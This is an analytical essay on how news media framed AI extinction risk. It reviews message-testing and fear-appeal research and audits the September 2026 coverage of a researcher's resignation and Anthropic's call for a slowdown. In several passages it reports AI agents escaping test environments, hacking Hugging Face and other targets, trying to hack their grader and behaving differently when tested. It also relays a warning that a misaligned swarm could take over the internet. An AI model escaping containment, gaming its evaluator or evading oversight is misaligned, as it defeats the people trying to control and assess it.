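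Jecker could accept all of this, because she was worried about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't". Readers can care about biased algorithms as much as ever even when a newspaper takes its only AI reporter off that subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments don't settle whether extinction talk affects funding, expertise and what regulators attend to.

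*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies weak points in that version of the claim. It assumes that extinction talk caused the investment and hype that supposedly distract people, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if extinction talk did cause the hype, someone would have to show that the hype reduced work on present harms. A newsroom could check its own record by counting its stories about biased algorithms in the months before and after it began covering extinction.

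### Tests of AI messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. They discuss a possible counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that raised public concern, but argue that its viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War.

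The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations and wanted to know which messages lead to action. Their result doesn't show which risk is greatest, or that readers disbelieve warnings of extinction. The result is also a year old, and AI has been in the news often since then.

More recent focus groups suggest that one message can effectively cover both present and future harms. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women using "dial tests", in which people register their reactions moment by moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety guardrails worked with all of them. The story begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked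 others, and ends with future catastrophe. Reactions to the whole story can't show whether naming OpenAI mattered.

Noah C. Wilson reports a larger-sounding effect from a pilot study. After reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison group that read something else, and people who have just read an argument can often guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

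The closest evidence on inevitability is the 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute. Most Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and nearly two-thirds wanted a pause until it is proven safe, so at least a tenth of adults must have wanted a pause despite expecting the technology. The poll can't show whether more people would have supported a pause if they had thought superhuman AI was avoidable.

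No published experiment appears to have tested the three choices this far into a story about AI while keeping everything else the same:

| What a writer may believe | Nearest evidence | The missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the company makes readers hold it responsible | Crash reports that make the driver the one who acts | One AI story with the company's name and without it |
| Calling AI inevitable makes readers give up | A poll in which many people expect superhuman AI and want a pause | One forecast worded as certain and as conditional |
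| A call to halt AI wins readers over, or drives them away | Experiments on trust in scientists who recommend policies | One article with the call and without it |

### Doom, hope and efficacy

Climate researchers have done more of this work. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies, and willingness to share information on social media. They also measured how much effort people put into a tedious task, picking out certain numbers on a screen, when the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

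A message of doom, designed to cause negative emotions, increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. No intervention increased tree planting, and several, including the message of doom, reduced it. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but only by 2.6%. An editor who judges a frightening AI story by its shares could therefore wrongly conclude that it moved people to act.

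Frightening messages persuade better when people believe they can do something about the danger. Psychologists call this belief "efficacy", and it can be about what one person or a whole society can do. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers, many about health, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). On average, messages that aroused fear changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could respond effectively.

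The evidence doesn't show that every frightening article needs a hopeful ending. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended either in disaster or with possible solutions. The ending in disaster made students who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical about warming. But in *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals* (2020), Brandi Morris and colleagues found that pessimistic endings made people think the risk was greater and, in one of three studies, made them more confident that action would help.

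The lesson that sharing, opinion and effort can change independently probably applies to AI, since nothing about it is specific to the climate. The sizes of the effects may differ, because most people have heard about climate change for decades and have a settled, often partisan, view of it, whereas opinions about AI are newer and may be easier to change. It is also harder to give readers a sense of efficacy about AI. Someone worried about the climate can insulate a house or plant a tree, but a reader worried about superintelligence has no equivalent at home and depends on what companies and governments do. Telling most readers that they can make a difference would be an exaggeration, but a story can truthfully give them something to act on, such as the date of a committee's vote on a bill and the names of its members.

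### How to read such a study

A writer reading about a new experiment on AI messages should check who took part. Hoes and Gilardi recruited people through a paid survey website, and Springer and Harwood used communication students. Such samples can show that two versions of a story have different effects, but they are a poor guide to how large the difference would be among a newspaper's readers.

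In nearly all these experiments, participants read one text and answered questions immediately afterward. An ordinary reader sees many stories, some of them contradictory, and forgets most. Seeing similar stories repeatedly could strengthen an effect, and conflicting stories could cancel it. Boukes's study of real coverage is closer to ordinary life, but people choose their own news, so it is harder to tell what caused a change.

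Stating a view also takes less effort than acting on it. Ticking a box in favour of a pause takes a second, while writing to a legislator takes half an hour, so a study that counts letters sent is stronger evidence of mobilisation than one that asks who intends to write.

The size of an effect matters as well as its statistical significance. In the German crash study, 76.1% of those who read the usual wording chose the safer street plan, compared with 79.7% of those who read the version with context. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, when a share *p* of people agree overall, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

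n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.78 and d = 0.036, the study needed about 2,100 people in each group, but it had only about 515. "Not significant" here means that the study was too small to tell whether context makes a difference, so a headline such as "Context makes no difference to policy" would be as wrong as one claiming that it does.

The missing AI experiment is feasible. Researchers could write eight versions of one article, with every combination of a named or unnamed company, a certain or conditional forecast, and a call to pause or none. Each choice would split all the participants in half, so by the same formula, about 4,200 people would be enough to detect a difference of this size for each choice on its own. That is fewer than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's third study.

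### Should a journalist write for effect?

Suppose the experiment showed that naming the company raises support for regulation by four points. Goddard would probably tell reporters to use the name. She said of crash reports that, given the lives at stake, more deliberate wording may be "nothing less than an ethical imperative" (Rutgers University's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020)). Every sentence affects readers somehow, so a reporter who refuses to learn how will still affect them unintentionally.

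Newsrooms already choose words for their effect in some cases. Many follow guidelines that discourage describing the method of a suicide, because of evidence that such reports can lead to imitation. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer suicides would be better, and few readers need to know the method. Reporting on AI is different because people disagree about whether to halt its development, and readers who are deciding need the facts that a campaigning reporter might be tempted to play down.

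Von Schneidemesser and Caviola defend their wording on different grounds, arguing that "Driver hits pedestrian" is more precise, and compatible with impartiality, because it describes the crash without implying that the driver was at fault. Their results complicate this, since readers of the driver-focused version blamed the driver more. The defence could still hold if the usual wording led readers to blame the driver too little. To know whether it did, a reporter needs evidence about the crash itself, which an experiment on readers can't provide.

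Writers can check their motives for naming a company by asking whether they would still name it if doing so reduced support for regulation. If they would take the name out, they were using it to persuade readers rather than to report who made the decision. That may be acceptable in a column labelled as opinion, provided it is accurate, but readers of a news report would have no way of knowing that the name was there to persuade them.

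Choosing subjects raises the same problem as choosing words. Trippenbach and colleagues found that talking about jobs mobilises people better than talking about extinction, and a campaigner may reasonably talk about jobs as a result. But a reporter who drops a well-supported story about loss of control for that reason is using a message test to decide what is news, and a columnist who does the same is open to Soares's complaint about people hiding what they really fear.

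Testing a draft on readers is still worthwhile if the questions check what they understood. An editor could give the hospital story to five people who have not worked on it and ask who removed the confirmation step, who knew about it, and whether anyone could have prevented the loss of the files. If three of them say the AI agent removed the step, the story needs rewriting, whatever they think about halting AI development.

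## A worked example: the coverage of September 2026

In September 2026, an AI researcher's resignation post reached more than 100 million people overnight, and four days later the leaders of the biggest AI developers called for slower progress. Reporters had to decide quickly whom to name, how to word a forecast, which remedies to mention and whom to quote, with little time to test their stories on readers first. We can compare their decisions using a one-page sheet of questions.

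### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

Concern had been growing since the summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) well enough to keep going responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

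On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In his view, neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that the more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three statements.

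In an interview with Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He therefore no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

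Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on Saturday, September 12. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that, at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

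He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the step on evaluators alone. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

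Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed 90 minutes after Musk. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their call was an "election-season psyop" or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they should restrain. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

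### What changed in the retelling

Some outlets changed a claim while shortening it. Egypt Independent made the worst error, reporting that Hubinger put the chance of extinction under 10%, the reverse of what he wrote. The Next Web quoted him correctly in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but then wrote that Anthropic, his employer, "is not on a path to finding" a plan. Hubinger's phrase was "not clearly on track", which leaves open that Anthropic might be.

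The Associated Press softened one of Coxon's claims. Its report, published by MPR News as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), said Coxon warned that "some" people in AI development believe it could threaten human life. Coxon had written about "the people building AI" in general, and about AI killing everyone. An editor may reasonably doubt that he can speak for the whole industry, but it is better to report what he claimed and then add that he can't speak for everyone in it.

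The headlines had more faults than the articles under them. *Fortune* ran a later version of the AP report, Huamani (2026), as *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Its headline put Coxon "at the lab" for three years, but the text correctly divided that time between two companies. Mills's headline called him a "whistleblower". People usually expect a whistleblower to reveal wrongdoing, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. The word "doomsayer" in The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* invites readers to dismiss him before they know what he said. "Former Anthropic researcher" avoids both problems.

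It also mattered whom the coverage described as acting. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled an essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. A threat expresses an intention, whereas Hubinger had estimated a risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) included the question "Why are we racing" toward such a technology. Coxon had written "they" and named two companies, so "we" spread the responsibility to people who have never trained a model.

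Berkowitz's phrase "hit the brakes" made a day of statements sound like an action. He was more careful in his article, where he noted that nobody yet knew whether the companies would agree on what "slow" means or follow through.

### Two opinions about the slowdown

The Korea Herald's *AI acceleration* (2026), an editorial of September 16, took Amodei's call seriously but judged that "a global brake is unlikely to work" because too many companies and governments stand to gain from continuing, and the United States and China each hesitate to slow down while the other presses ahead. The editorial argued that AI arms control would be harder than nuclear arms control, because software changes quickly, many private firms develop it, and inspectors would need access that companies and governments are unlikely to grant. It wanted governments to set enforceable rules and not leave AI companies to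 write them alone.

However, the editorial recommended that South Korea advance quickly while building in safety, since slowing down would leave the country dependent on others. This may be good advice for one country, but every government that speeds up because it expects others to do so gives them another reason not to slow down, which helps make the editorial's prediction come true.

The columnist Parmy Olson thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) argued that if he truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, particularly on AI agents that can create their own successors. She cited as precedents biologists' brief 1974 moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments and the United Arab Emirates' agreement not to enrich uranium.

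She also argued, with investors in mind, that Anthropic could be very valuable as a boring "IT provider", because many businesses would rather have small, cheap models than superintelligence, and most have not yet worked out how to use the technology they can already buy. This is a good reply to the claim that a halt would ruin the company, but it does not answer the Korea Herald's objection, because a rival could carry on with whatever research Anthropic gave up.

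### An audit sheet

These questions turn the choices a writer makes into something a second person can check:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who acts in the headline and first paragraphs? | The subject of each main verb: an AI system, a company, a person or nobody |
| Which companies and people does the text connect with causing the danger? | Their names, and any decision the text attributes to them |
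| Is the future fixed or conditional? | "Fixed" if harm will come; "possible" if it could come but the text names no decision that would change the odds; "conditional" if the text names one |
| Which remedies appear? | Every measure the text mentions, and who wants it |
| Whom does the text quote? | Names, and present and past employers |
| Does the text endorse a remedy? | "Yes" only if the writer recommends it without attributing it to anyone |

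Six texts serve as a trial. The AP report, Mills's interview and the article in The Next Web appeared before Amodei's essay. The Korea Herald's editorial, Olson's column and the news report *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) appeared with it or after it. The coding is this report's own and covers the headline and about the first 400 words of each text, ending at a paragraph break. The two shortest texts are roughly that long, so the limit keeps the longer ones from having more names and remedies counted just because of their length.

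| Text | Who acts in the headline | Connected with the danger | Future | Remedies mentioned | People quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPR News (AP) | Coxon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Possible | More monitoring by the companies | Coxon |
| Mills | Coxon | Anthropic | Possible | None | Coxon |
| The Next Web | Coxon, and "AI labs" in his accusation | Anthropic, OpenAI | Possible | None | Coxon, Hubinger |
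| Berkowitz | Amodei and Altman | OpenAI | Conditional | Slowdown, evaluators, agreements between countries, limits on chip sales, a testing law | Amodei, Sarah Heck of Anthropic |
| The Korea Herald | Nobody | OpenAI | Conditional | Slowdown, evaluators, enforceable rules (endorsed) | Amodei |
| Olson | Nobody | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amodei, Altman | Conditional | Slowdown, evaluators, a halt to the riskiest research (endorsed) | Amodei, Coxon |

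The same coding gives these counts:

| Feature | Texts out of six |
|---|---|
| An AI system acts in the headline | 0 |
| An AI system does, or could do, something harmful in the text | 6 |
| The text connects a named company with the danger | 6 |
| The text criticises a named executive's decisions | 1 |
| Harm is certain | 0 |
| The text names a decision that would change the danger | 3 |
| The text mentions slowing or halting AI development | 3 |
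| The text mentions new government rules | 2 |
| The writer endorses a remedy | 2 |
| The text quotes a named person who never worked for Anthropic | 0 |

No text treats disaster as certain, but the three early ones mention nothing that would make it less likely. The Next Web calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", because nobody at the companies believes that they can stop alone. The three later texts all mention a slowdown, as expected when a slowdown was the news. Reporters could have mentioned one without waiting for Amodei, though. The July statement was already public on September 9, and one sentence about it would have told readers that employees had asked for a way to slow down. By the next morning, the longer AP report by Huamani included Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a bill to pause AI development, which the AP treated as an ordinary political proposal (what Hallin called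 legitimate controversy).

The table quotes four people, Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei and Heck, all of whom work or worked for Anthropic. The only other sources in it are institutions, Anthropic in the AP report and the Chinese government in the Korea Herald. Berkowitz quoted the outsiders Musk, Altman and then the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, but only after the first 400 words. Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Huamani's version of the AP report, which is not one of the six, brought in the UN's human rights chief and Sanders sooner.

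These figures do not measure the press as a whole. The six texts were chosen for variety, and two come from Axios. Television, podcasts and Chinese newspapers are missing. The AP report counts once, although many outlets can run it. One coder made every judgment, and nobody checked them. Some were close. The Korea Herald thinks a slowdown will probably fail, which made it hard to decide whether the future it describes is conditional. The Next Web reported Coxon's view that companies should not decide alone, and it was hard to decide whether that amounts to a remedy.

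Even a random sample of six texts would be weak evidence that a feature missing from all six is rare in the coverage. If a share *p* of all coverage has the feature, the chance that six random texts all lack it is (1 − *p*)⁶, which is still about 5% when *p* is 39%. The counts are useful for testing claims that the press "always" or "never" does something, since a few counterexamples are enough to refute them.

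### Did talk of doom protect executives?

The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argued in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that talk of doom helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, prepares the way for laws that protect them from competition, and distracts the public from other harms. He wrote that such talk also puts "artificial distance between tech execs and their bad choices".

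The table partly supports the point about distance. All six texts connect a company with the danger, but only Olson criticises an executive's decision. The AP report and Mills's interview do not name a chief executive, and The Next Web mentions Amodei only near the end. All six describe AI systems as doing the damage, as when the AP reported that the companies' models "had broken out of testing environments". The AP report does not identify who decided what those models could access or how closely to watch them.

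It is much less clear that talk of doom caused the omission. Coxon accused two companies by name in a warning about extinction that reached more people than most investigations do. Olson, who finds the danger alarming enough to justify a halt, is also the hardest on Amodei. To show that talk of doom creates distance, Bode would need to compare this coverage with coverage of a present harm. He links twice to an article about the nH Predict lawsuit, which would be a good comparison because a researcher could count how many stories about the case name an executive.

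In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. An executive trying to avoid responsibility by calling the technology unstoppable would not write this. But the people who build AI are a large group, and a reporter could ask Amodei which of his own choices have raised the risk.

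Two of Bode's other claims go too far. He wrote that the press had told the public software had gained human-level awareness, but none of the six texts makes that claim. The closest is Coxon's remark to Mills that models "know when they're being tested", which describes their behavior in tests and does not require consciousness. Bode also wrote that nothing had changed. He was right that Congress had passed no law, but Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled their bill the day before, and OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced work that month. Bode could fairly reply that a bill is not a law and that OpenAI's account of its own pause needs checking.

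He also attacked Coxon as a source, pointing out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had said on Fox News that President Trump was good at making deals. He did not mention that Coxon had worked at OpenAI for longer. Coxon's opinion of Trump may affect how far people trust his political judgment, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Did the press cover the wrong story?

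The media critic Jeff Jarvis thought reporters should have focused on AI executives' overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously), and on the wealth and access to power that let executives pursue them. He complained that reporters treat the "self-serving heads of companies" as experts. Downes (2026) summarised the argument in *They’re Covering the Wrong AI Story* and called it overstated and even crude, but said "it's not wrong".

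The table supports Jarvis on who gets to speak. Three of the six texts quote Amodei, none quotes an independent scientist, and none explains the philosophies Jarvis lists. His remark that many AI executives left college early is less useful. Altman did, but Amodei and Hassabis have doctorates, and their degrees do not make them disinterested.

"The wrong story" is a judgment about importance, which no count can settle. A profile of Amodei's beliefs might explain why he builds something he considers dangerous, but it would not tell readers whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Readers need computer security experts who do not work for him to answer that. Reporters also have less need to choose between the two stories than Jarvis implies. A reporter could have asked such an expert about the 6-to-12-month figure on September 12 and still published a profile the following week.

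### Insiders' warnings and the watchdog role

Axios defended its coverage in the article that printed the researchers' posts. In a note to readers, two of its journalists admitted that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". They still thought that members of Congress and federal agencies in particular needed to know that AI's creators saw a possible catastrophe. They acknowledged the criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products, but replied that Axios had been talking for months with dozens of people inside the companies who had seen models the public had not, and who were increasingly frightened.

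This is a strong case for publishing. If engineers at a chemical plant publicly said it had a one in ten chance of destroying the city, editors would report it without waiting for proof. Hubinger's beliefs about his employer's safety plans are themselves news, because planning for safety is his job. As The Next Web wrote, the number was newsworthy because of who was willing to say it, and such estimates "are not measurements".

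Watchdogs should do more than this, however, and the early texts mostly report what employees fear, not what the companies have done. Mills went furthest, asking Coxon whether he had seen Anthropic compromise safety and printing his answer, which helped the company. Reporters could similarly have asked Hubinger which models he would have held back, whom he told, and what they replied.

Amodei's promise gave reporters another subject to investigate. Once outside evaluators are working inside Anthropic, a reporter can ask who chose them, whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval, and what happens if they object to a release. The answers would be evidence about the company's conduct, and would be useful even if the fear of extinction turned out to be mistaken.

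### One paragraph rewritten three ways

Berkowitz's report of September 12 opened with Amodei "calling for an immediate slowdown in the pace of AI development" and warning of potentially devastating consequences within months "otherwise". The opening is short and mostly fair, and the word "otherwise" makes the forecast conditional. "Immediate" is doubtful, since two of Amodei's three steps depend on agreements that could take years. Three invented rewrites show other ways to report the same news.

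One puts Anthropic's conduct beside its chief executive's words:

> Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies on Saturday to slow the development of more powerful models. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The only step it has now promised to take alone is to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

Readers learn what the company has done and can hold it to a promise that somebody can check. But the paragraph could imply that Amodei is a hypocrite, so the next sentence should give Anthropic's explanation that its competitors were pressing ahead. The paragraph also omits the reason for his call, so a reader might think the dispute is about corporate promises.

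Another rewrite concentrates on the forecast:

> Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned on Saturday that AI agents could be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months if companies keep making them more capable without making them safer. He believes that slowing down for a year or two to do safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

From this opening, readers learn what the danger depends on and get a date by which they can begin to judge the warning. But Amodei is the only source for both the warning and the proposed cure, and his company was preparing to sell shares. A news report with this opening would need to quote an outside expert and disclose that financial interest near the top. It would also need to make clear that Amodei described the 6 to 12 months as a worry, not as the result of a calculation.

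The last rewrite takes a side:

> Dario Amodei is right that AI companies should slow down, but outside evaluators will not slow them. Anthropic should immediately stop its research on AI that builds its own successors, and Congress should make every other American company stop too.

The paragraph makes clear what the writer wants and who would have to act, so an opponent knows exactly what to argue against. It belongs on an opinion page, clearly labeled as opinion. In the rest of the column, the writer would have to explain how Congress could tell that a company had stopped, what the United States should do if China did not stop, and what people would lose if the research stopped. Amodei's essay begins with the benefits he expects from AI, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A columnist who wants to stop this research should find out how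 many future cures depend on it and how many could come from the models that companies already have.
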